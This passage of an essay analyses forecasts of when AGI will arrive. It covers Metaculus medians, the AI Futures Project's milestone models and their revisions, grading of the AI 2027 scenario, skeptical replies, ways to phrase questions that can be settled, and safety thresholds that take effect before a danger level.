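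The Turing test is also open to argument. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on LessWrong, called it the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only adversarial one, where judges actively try to identify the machine. A model can fool ordinary people in short conversations and still fail with judges who know its weaknesses.

The question may therefore have stayed open partly because nobody has put one system through all four tests, which no company has much commercial reason to do. Astra played the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 efficiently, but those games are turn-based, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps.

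The companion question about the first "general" AI system is much more demanding. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site. Metaculus also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, do well on exam questions in each of dozens of subjects, and solve programming problems. A system that could do every desk job but couldn't assemble the model car would not qualify.

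In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 3, 2027 for weakly general AI and November 8, 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the first and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the second. Earlier forecasts come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the newsletter *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), and *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a betting question that includes the median from the day it opened.

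| When someone recorded the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the end of 2025 (exact day unknown) | October 2025 | – |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | July 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Metaculus's question on weakly general AI was still unresolved after October 2025. The median forecast for general AI then moved 32 months earlier in eight months, while the median for weakly general AI moved by five months. That makes sense if news about AI's abilities affects forecasts of general AI, while forecasts of weakly general AI depend more on whether somebody runs the tests and how Metaculus interprets the question's rules.

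The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI gave a 25% chance that it would arrive before September 23, 2026, a date that had already passed when the site displayed the forecast. Some members may have thought that an existing system qualified and that Metaculus would eventually agree. Others had probably not updated their predictions.

The platform's forecasts aren't always consistent. The median forecast for the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence was 28 months, which would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first "general" AI. Medians of such lopsided forecasts don't add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the 28-month question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. The model car requirement could also explain some of the discrepancy, since a superintelligence might exist before anyone gave it robotic hands suited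 to the task.

Only 35 Metaculus members have forecast annual world economic growth five years after AGI. Their combined forecast is 7.4 percent, and the middle half of their forecasts runs from 3.4 to 11.6 percent. Growth of 7.4 percent would be far above historical rates, but too low to count as even a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project uses a model instead of a vote. It avoids a single date for AGI by forecasting several milestones:

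| Milestone | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

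The group uses "AGI" for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a much higher standard than matching an educated adult. The first two milestones describe choices a company would make, so they can happen without any system being general. They are also hard to observe, because no company is likely to fire its engineers as an experiment.

The model estimates how much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, AI needs to reach Automated Coder. It then simulates how automated coding and better research judgment speed up further progress. Until August, the group set the requirement for Automated Coder by choosing a METR time horizon, but it was never clear which horizon was long enough, or whether any finite one would be.

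*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much this choice mattered. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. He and Eli Lifland had also concluded from METR's newer data that the horizon was doubling faster than they had thought.

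In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement, revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so in the simple version of the method, the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

$$t = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

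Here t is the time until Automated Coder, d is the doubling time, U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 from an Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

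The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic staff reported an average of 4 in April, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR considered its figures too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The same formula gives September 2027 with an uplift of 4 and May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2.

| Median date for Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
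|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Brendan Halstead's August median was January 2029. The three forecasters work together on one model, yet their medians are up to 26 months apart, and Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. In August they were encouraged that all three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates, but this is only mild support because the same people chose the inputs for each.

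### The November revision

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again in November in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if companies don't deliberately slow down much. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group's estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

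They checked the new date with several simple methods and with the full model:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
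| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

For the last method, Lifland and colleagues ran the model with many combinations of inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Most of these runs gave very early dates because AI already had good research judgment in them, typically equal to a median researcher's by September. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later because the speedup then grew less steeply from May to November.

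The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's report or on other data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's acceleration was smaller or had a different cause, nearly all the dates would move together.

Lifland and colleagues had no firm explanation for why their model had been so wrong. They looked at different inputs and at changes to the model, and called the analysis "highly preliminary". Their leading possible explanations include the effect of coding AI that falls just short of an Automated Coder. They also inferred that each extra point on the capabilities index must recently have been adding more to the speed of research than earlier points did. If that is right, usefulness rose less smoothly than test scores suggested, and the two could diverge again in either direction.

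### Grading *AI 2027*

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues), a scenario published in April 2025 that describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later, although many readers took the title as a prediction. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still think it will probably arrive later, for example by giving 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 a 15 percent chance and each later year less.

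In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and concluded that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change expected to take 13 months takes 20, and the scenario's takeoff, which spans 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The specific forecasts in AI 2027 had mixed results. It predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The graph of time horizons published with the scenario contained an error. Actual time horizons were well behind that graph but on schedule against the corrected curve, which rose more slowly.

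The overall grade also depends on how one combines the results. It was 58 to 66 percent when averaged over categories and 75 percent when averaged over individual predictions. Newer data raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 percent. That is a good record for a detailed scenario that many people had dismissed as science fiction, although the hardest predictions are about 2027.

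In February, the group thought AI's effect on the pace of research was one of the areas furthest behind the scenario, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By November, they thought it was five months ahead. The change is probably due both to very fast growth in the effect and to the lack of any reliable way to measure it.

### Skeptical forecasts and current results

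Two of the arguments that skeptics could make in the spring of 2025 against AGI arriving by 2030 no longer hold. One was that no model scored even 5 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but Metaculus members now expect the best score of 2026 to be about 96.5 percent. The other was that each new model seemed only moderately better than the last, but AI has since gone from answering exam questions to proving famous conjectures. Skeptics could also point out that most experts expected AGI to take many decades, and expert opinion still favors them, though less strongly. The argument that AI had barely affected productivity has held up best, but slow adoption could also explain the small effect.

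Tadepalli (2026), a more recent skeptic, accepts most of this progress. He replied to the AI Futures Project on November 22 in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had earlier endorsed METR's findings on Anthropic but became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them.

His most important point is that faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon be good at everything else. A Superhuman AI Researcher might still need years of data from hospitals, courts or factories to match the experts there. Current results support him, since the best models still fall short on Hong and colleagues' office tasks and on METR's tasks that need judgment. But better AI researchers might find ways to learn from much less data, which no experiment has tested yet.

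Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training runs but not in the computing power used for experiments. By one model, doubling the usual amount of that computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast, and he expects the extra computing power to be roughly as important as AI's help. But the 1.24 figure implies a smaller role. If Anthropic's pace doubled and experiments account for a factor of 1.24, a factor of 1.6 remains, which is more than two thirds of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. An equal split would require a factor of 1.41 from each, which under the same model would take about three times the usual computing power. He also argues that Anthropic would buy more computing power *because* AI had made its researchers more productive, which would make AI an indirect cause of that part too.

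Tadepalli is more convincing when he disputes staff claims that AI makes them twelve times as fast. By his calculation, even a factor of seven implies that Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40 percent of their colleagues or 30 percent of their team's computing power. He calculates that this corresponds to working only 1.3 times as fast. The full benefit of AI is larger, because the comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.3 and 12.

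He also points to Google DeepMind, whose new Gemini models have caught up with the public models of OpenAI and Anthropic. If secret internal AI were now decisive, he argues, a company thought to have weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This is decent evidence against one company pulling far ahead, but weak evidence for a later date, because AGI could come just as soon from three companies as from one.

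His case makes Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 look less likely than the AI Futures Project thinks. It is a weaker argument against a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which only requires AI to be good at AI research.

### Comparing surveys, crowds and models

Surveys are the best way to find out what a whole profession believes, and randomly assigning different wordings of a question shows how firmly people hold those beliefs. Changing "task" to "occupation" moved the answer by 69 years, so most respondents probably had no settled date in mind. AI researchers also have no special training in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out. Their survey appeared in a journal two years after they ran it, and the field had changed a great deal by then.

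A platform like Metaculus reacts to news within days and eventually has to settle its questions, so its members can learn from their mistakes. But they are forecasting when a question's written criteria will be met, so a requirement involving an Atari game can move the median. Models let a reader who disagrees with an input replace it and see how the date changes, but they can also give a false impression of precision, as the AI Futures Project found in November.

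No method has a clearly better record of accuracy. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 short-term questions from 2022, but these also covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. On AI alone, Todd concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, experts had done somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. He also reviewed his own 2025 prediction that AI would reach 97 percent on FrontierMath by 2030; it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters, however, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This record suggests expecting AI abilities sooner than experts do, but moving forecasts of economic effects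 forward by less.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports survey results in which 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. More than half the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers. The staff know more about the technology and see unreleased models, but people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and AI already does more of the work there than in most workplaces.

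The forecasts also make different political assumptions. The researchers' task question assumed no major disruption to science, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies go about as fast as they can. OpenAI has already shelved one model over safety, and Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause. If it did, and a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2031, their forecast for 2027 would not have been wrong, because it assumed that companies would not slow down.

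## How to forecast AGI as an event and as a gradual process

Most forecasts from surveys, forecasting platforms and models are dates, which suits the view that AGI is an event. A forecaster who expects AGI to arrive gradually should instead predict ranges for AI's abilities, releases and uses at fixed times, such as the end of each year.

### A probability for each year

A forecast of an event gives a probability for each year and for the event never happening. A single year is a poor summary because it doesn't show how wide the range is. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord illustrates this with Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, but his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord points out that most people who hear "4 years" would take it to mean three to five.

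A forecaster who treats AGI as an event can keep saying it is "about ten years" away without necessarily making a mistake. Suppose AGI depends on one insight, which has a 7 percent chance of coming in any given year. The median date is then about nine and a half years away. If five years pass without the insight, the median is still nine and a half years away, because the annual chance is still 7 percent.

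It is hard to judge the accuracy of someone who forecasts AGI as a single event, because AGI can arrive only once. It takes a couple of hundred settled questions to tell whether a forecaster's 70 percent forecasts should have been 60 percent.

### A range for each date

Epoch AI forecasts gradual progress on its Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. (Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5 gives 18 points a year, but that includes a one-time jump of almost five points when reasoning models appeared.) Thirteen releases set records in the 21 months to June 2026. Extending their trend to September 3, the day Astra came out, gives a score of 165.3, with a 90 percent range of 162 to 171, and Astra scored 166.

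The forecast range for the end of 2026 is 166 to 176. At 14 points a year, that ten-point range equals almost nine months of progress, so even a good forecast of ability leaves a lot of doubt about when AI will reach a given level.

Anyone can check a path forecast at each new release, although the results aren't independent of one another. A path forecast may also be steadier than a forecast of when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expected dates for AGI moved much closer after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then further away again in late 2025, while AI kept getting a bit more useful every month.

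But a gradual path has no clear point at which AGI arrives, as Ord points out in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). To get a date from it, a forecaster has to choose a threshold.

### One path and nine dates

Suppose that on January 1, 2027, a company's best internal model scores 100 on an ability index, and that the score rises by 15 points a year. A loose definition of AGI requires 115 points, a stricter one 130 and the strictest 145. The time until the company reaches a threshold is

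$$t = \frac{\theta - x}{r}$$

where θ is the threshold, x is today's score and r is the rise per year. The three waits are one, two and three years, so definitions 15 points apart give dates a year apart. If the score rises by 30 points a year, the gaps shrink to six months. Rates do change this much. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimated that its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterward.

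Now suppose the company releases a model on the first day of every March, June, September and December. Testing takes four months, so each release is the best model the company had four months earlier. At the original rate, the company's best model reaches 115 points on January 1, 2028. The model released that March dates from November and scores just under 115, so customers first get a model above 115 in June. Wide use follows three years after release.

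| Threshold | In the laboratory | On sale | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | January 2028 | June 2028 | June 2031 |
| 130 | January 2029 | June 2029 | June 2032 |
| 145 | January 2030 | June 2030 | June 2033 |

All nine dates are defensible, and they span almost five and a half years, even though nobody disagrees about what the technology can do.

If progress is twice as fast from the start, the loosest and strictest definitions are one year apart instead of two, but the wait between laboratory and wide use is still three years and five months. So the choice of definition matters less, compared with the choice of stage, when AI improves faster.

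Cotra writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that when AGI seems only a few years away, changing the definition can easily double or triple a median forecast. In the example, the strictest threshold is three times as far away as the loosest. If all three thresholds were 150 points farther away, the waits would be 11, 12 and 13 years, and the choice of threshold would hardly matter.

At 15 points a year, each release in the example gains less than four points, and customers see the thresholds passed one at a time, with three other releases in between. Smooth progress would look like an event if a single release passed all three thresholds, because people who disagreed about the definition could then all name the same launch as the arrival of AGI. For that to happen, the score would have to rise by more than 120 points a year.

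Real definitions of AGI don't fall into such a neat order from loose to strict. Ord warns against assuming that all abilities arrive together, and a system might meet most of a strict definition while failing one part of a loose one.

### AGI in the lab and in the field

The three-year delay in the example represents a process that may be long and uneven. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman divided this process into parts in a 2023 essay, *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* People might say AGI exists once there is one human-level system, without a body, that needs a whole data center to run, or they might wait until a factory can order a thousand affordable android workers for Monday morning.

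Newman lists ten things that can change between those two points. The system has to become cheap, and there have to be enough chips to run many copies. It may need to get better and faster, work without help and learn particular jobs. It also has to function in real workplaces, be safe and reliable, and have a body for some kinds of work. Finally, people have to adopt it.

He estimated that the cost of running an AGI might take six years to fall from $1,000 an hour, when it would be a laboratory curiosity, to $1 an hour, when it would be "profoundly transformative". In 2023, better chips and algorithms were cutting the cost of running a given level of AI to about a tenth every two years, and the fall would take three such cuts.

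Newman therefore wants forecasters to map the rollout, because different consequences would follow at different points along it. A few expert-level systems in one laboratory might be enough to design a biological weapon. It might take thousands or millions of virtual workers for AI to speed up its own development significantly. Transforming the whole economy would take many millions, probably with robotic bodies.

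He expected the process to last years and probably decades. That estimate may be too long, because several of the changes can happen at once, and AI that is good at research could speed up some of them. But intelligence alone might not remove the delay. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who lacks experience, relationships and trust, and so still has to apply for entry-level jobs. He thinks the system could take from six months to 20 years to become competent at senior work, depending on the job. Some lessons come from events that happen once a decade, and running more copies doesn't make those events come sooner.

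### Writing a question that can be settled

"Will we have AGI by 2030?" leaves almost everything open. A question that people can settle has to specify at least the following:

| What to specify | Possible wording | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System | One AI system on sale to the public, with any software its maker supplies | Credit for unreleased models or for several systems combined |
| Tasks | 200 unpublished projects from 20 office occupations, each taking a professional one to five days | Training on the test |
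| Comparison group | The median of ten professionals with at least five years' experience | A win over beginners |
| Cost | No more than a professional charges for the same project | A demonstration too expensive to use |
| Reliability | At least as good as the professionals on 95% of projects, first attempts only | Picking the best of many tries |
| Judges | Five experts per occupation, who don't know which work is the AI's | A company or a bettor deciding the result |
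| Deadline | December 31, 2030; if nobody has run the test six months later, the judges estimate the result | A question that stays open because nobody tests the system |

Changing one row can move the forecast date by more than a year. For example, if costs fall tenfold every two years, a system allowed to cost up to five times as much as a person would qualify 1.4 years sooner than if it could cost no more than a person.

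Reliability can matter as much. On METR's curve with β = 1, a system that completes eight-hour tasks half the time reaches 95 percent only on tasks of about 25 minutes. If its time horizon doubles every four months, it needs another 17 months to reach 95 percent on eight-hour tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute specified most of these points when it asked its expert panel about AGI, but it didn't specify how reliable the system had to be, so two panelists who agreed about the pace of progress could still have given dates more than a year apart.

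Questions about a panel's opinion also need careful wording. Someone who answers 40 percent to "What share of the panel will say in 2030 that AGI exists?" is estimating a share, not the probability that a majority will say so. They don't expect a majority, and might consider one very unlikely.

Choosing the right tasks is the hardest part. Wiblin (2026) considers the gap between clean test tasks and messy real work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure this gap are still odd experiments, such as putting an AI in charge of a real cafe. A set of 200 projects would be easier to judge but would miss much of what a manager does.

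Someone other than the forecaster can sometimes make a vague forecast testable. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025), Greenblatt took this to mean AI that could automate virtually all AI research, most remote scientific research and most remote office jobs. By his reading, the forecast would be wrong if AI was obviously incapable of any one of these by the start of July 2027. He gave the forecast about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

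Greenblatt also worked out what AI would have to do along the way if Anthropic was right. It would usually complete a day's engineering work inside an AI company by March 2026, two weeks' work by June and many months' work by September. He suggested halving METR's time horizon to estimate performance on such work. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours becomes 6, which is close to the March checkpoint. Astra's 40 hours become 20, or two and a half working days, which is far short of the September checkpoint. Even much better unreleased models would still have been well below it. But Greenblatt had been too cautious as well, because the trend he relied on implied a METR horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026.

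Another of his checkpoints was less useful because it was hard to measure. AI was supposed to make research engineers about five times as fast by September, but recent estimates of how much it speeds up researchers range from 1.3 to 12 times.

### Warning time and rules based on thresholds

Gradual progress gives people more chances to notice danger before it becomes extreme. Ord points out that people first encountered weak versions of cars and guns and learned from harms they could manage. If AI made five years of progress in one year, the world might skip the smaller failures that would have led to better safety rules.

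People may still not act on what they see. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky discusses an experiment in which smoke entered a room. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but students in groups were much less likely to. He concluded that people hold back because they fear looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm makes it acceptable to leave, and he expected no equivalent for AGI.

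AI companies have tried to create something like an alarm by setting thresholds in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of ability. Anthropic also hoped that reaching these levels would persuade governments and other companies to act.

In the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist before they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but admitted that its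 uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking others to do the same. The thresholds guided one cautious company but largely failed to create agreement.

A rule can allow for some of this uncertainty by taking effect before the danger level. The margin it needs is

$$m = r \times L + e$$

where r is the rise in the index per year, L is the number of years needed to put safeguards in place and e is the possible error in the score. Suppose the danger level is 130, safeguards take a year and scores can be off by 5 points. At 15 points a year, the margin is 20 and the rule should apply from 110. At 30 points a year, the margin is 35 and the rule should apply from 95, which the company in the earlier example has already passed.

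Nobody can set such a margin without an estimate of the speed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the path to AGI as continuous, and MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* called its message about the expected pace confusing. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, objected instead that the company's statement subtly favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Anthropic's experience with biology supports his concern, since even its longer study did not produce a clear answer.

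If a single release can exceed any safety margin, governments and companies would have to decide in advance who can stop a training run, and protect their systems before any test shows a need.

Preparation is also useful if AGI arrives gradually. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can't say exactly when they have entered it, but they can see it from below and rope themselves together before they reach it. Governments could likewise agree on precautions while AGI is still distant, instead of waiting until everyone accepts that it has arrived.

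### Evidence that should change a forecast

A forecaster can combine the two views. Greenblatt thinks breakthroughs big enough to disrupt the trend in AI happen about once every ten years. If one in five of them is enough for AGI, the chance of a sudden arrival is about 2 percent a year, or 10 percent over five years. If AGI also has a 40 percent chance of arriving through the existing trend over the same period, the combined chance is about 46 percent.

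Forecasters should change how much weight they give each view as new results come in. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to the view that AI progresses in sudden jumps and an 80 percent chance to the view that it progresses gradually. On the gradual view, 90 percent of leading models should score within Epoch AI's range and 5 percent above it. On the sudden view, 70 percent might score within the range and 30 percent above it. One score above the range would then raise the chance of the sudden view from 20 to 60 percent, while one inside the range would lower it only to 16 percent. But Astra's score fits the gradual view no better than it fits a third view, held by some people, that progress will be steady right up to a final jump.

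Other evidence for a gradual arrival would be competitors matching each advance within months, weak abilities such as long-term memory improving over several releases, or systems just short of AGI already having most of its economic value, as Christiano predicted. Scores for unreleased models would be especially informative because they could show whether the improvements between a company's internal models are as small as those between its public ones.

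A forecaster should take sudden arrival more seriously if a single design change greatly improves many unrelated abilities, including some that nobody trained the model for. The same is true if a company's lead over its competitors keeps growing, or if its research speeds up sharply once AI takes over the last research tasks that needed people. A score far above the trend is stronger evidence of sudden arrival if later models keep improving from that level than if progress pauses until the old trend catches up.

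A sensational launch, a declaration of AGI, or a benchmark score that rises from 5 to 98 percent in a year should change the forecast much less, because each can happen even when progress is gradual.
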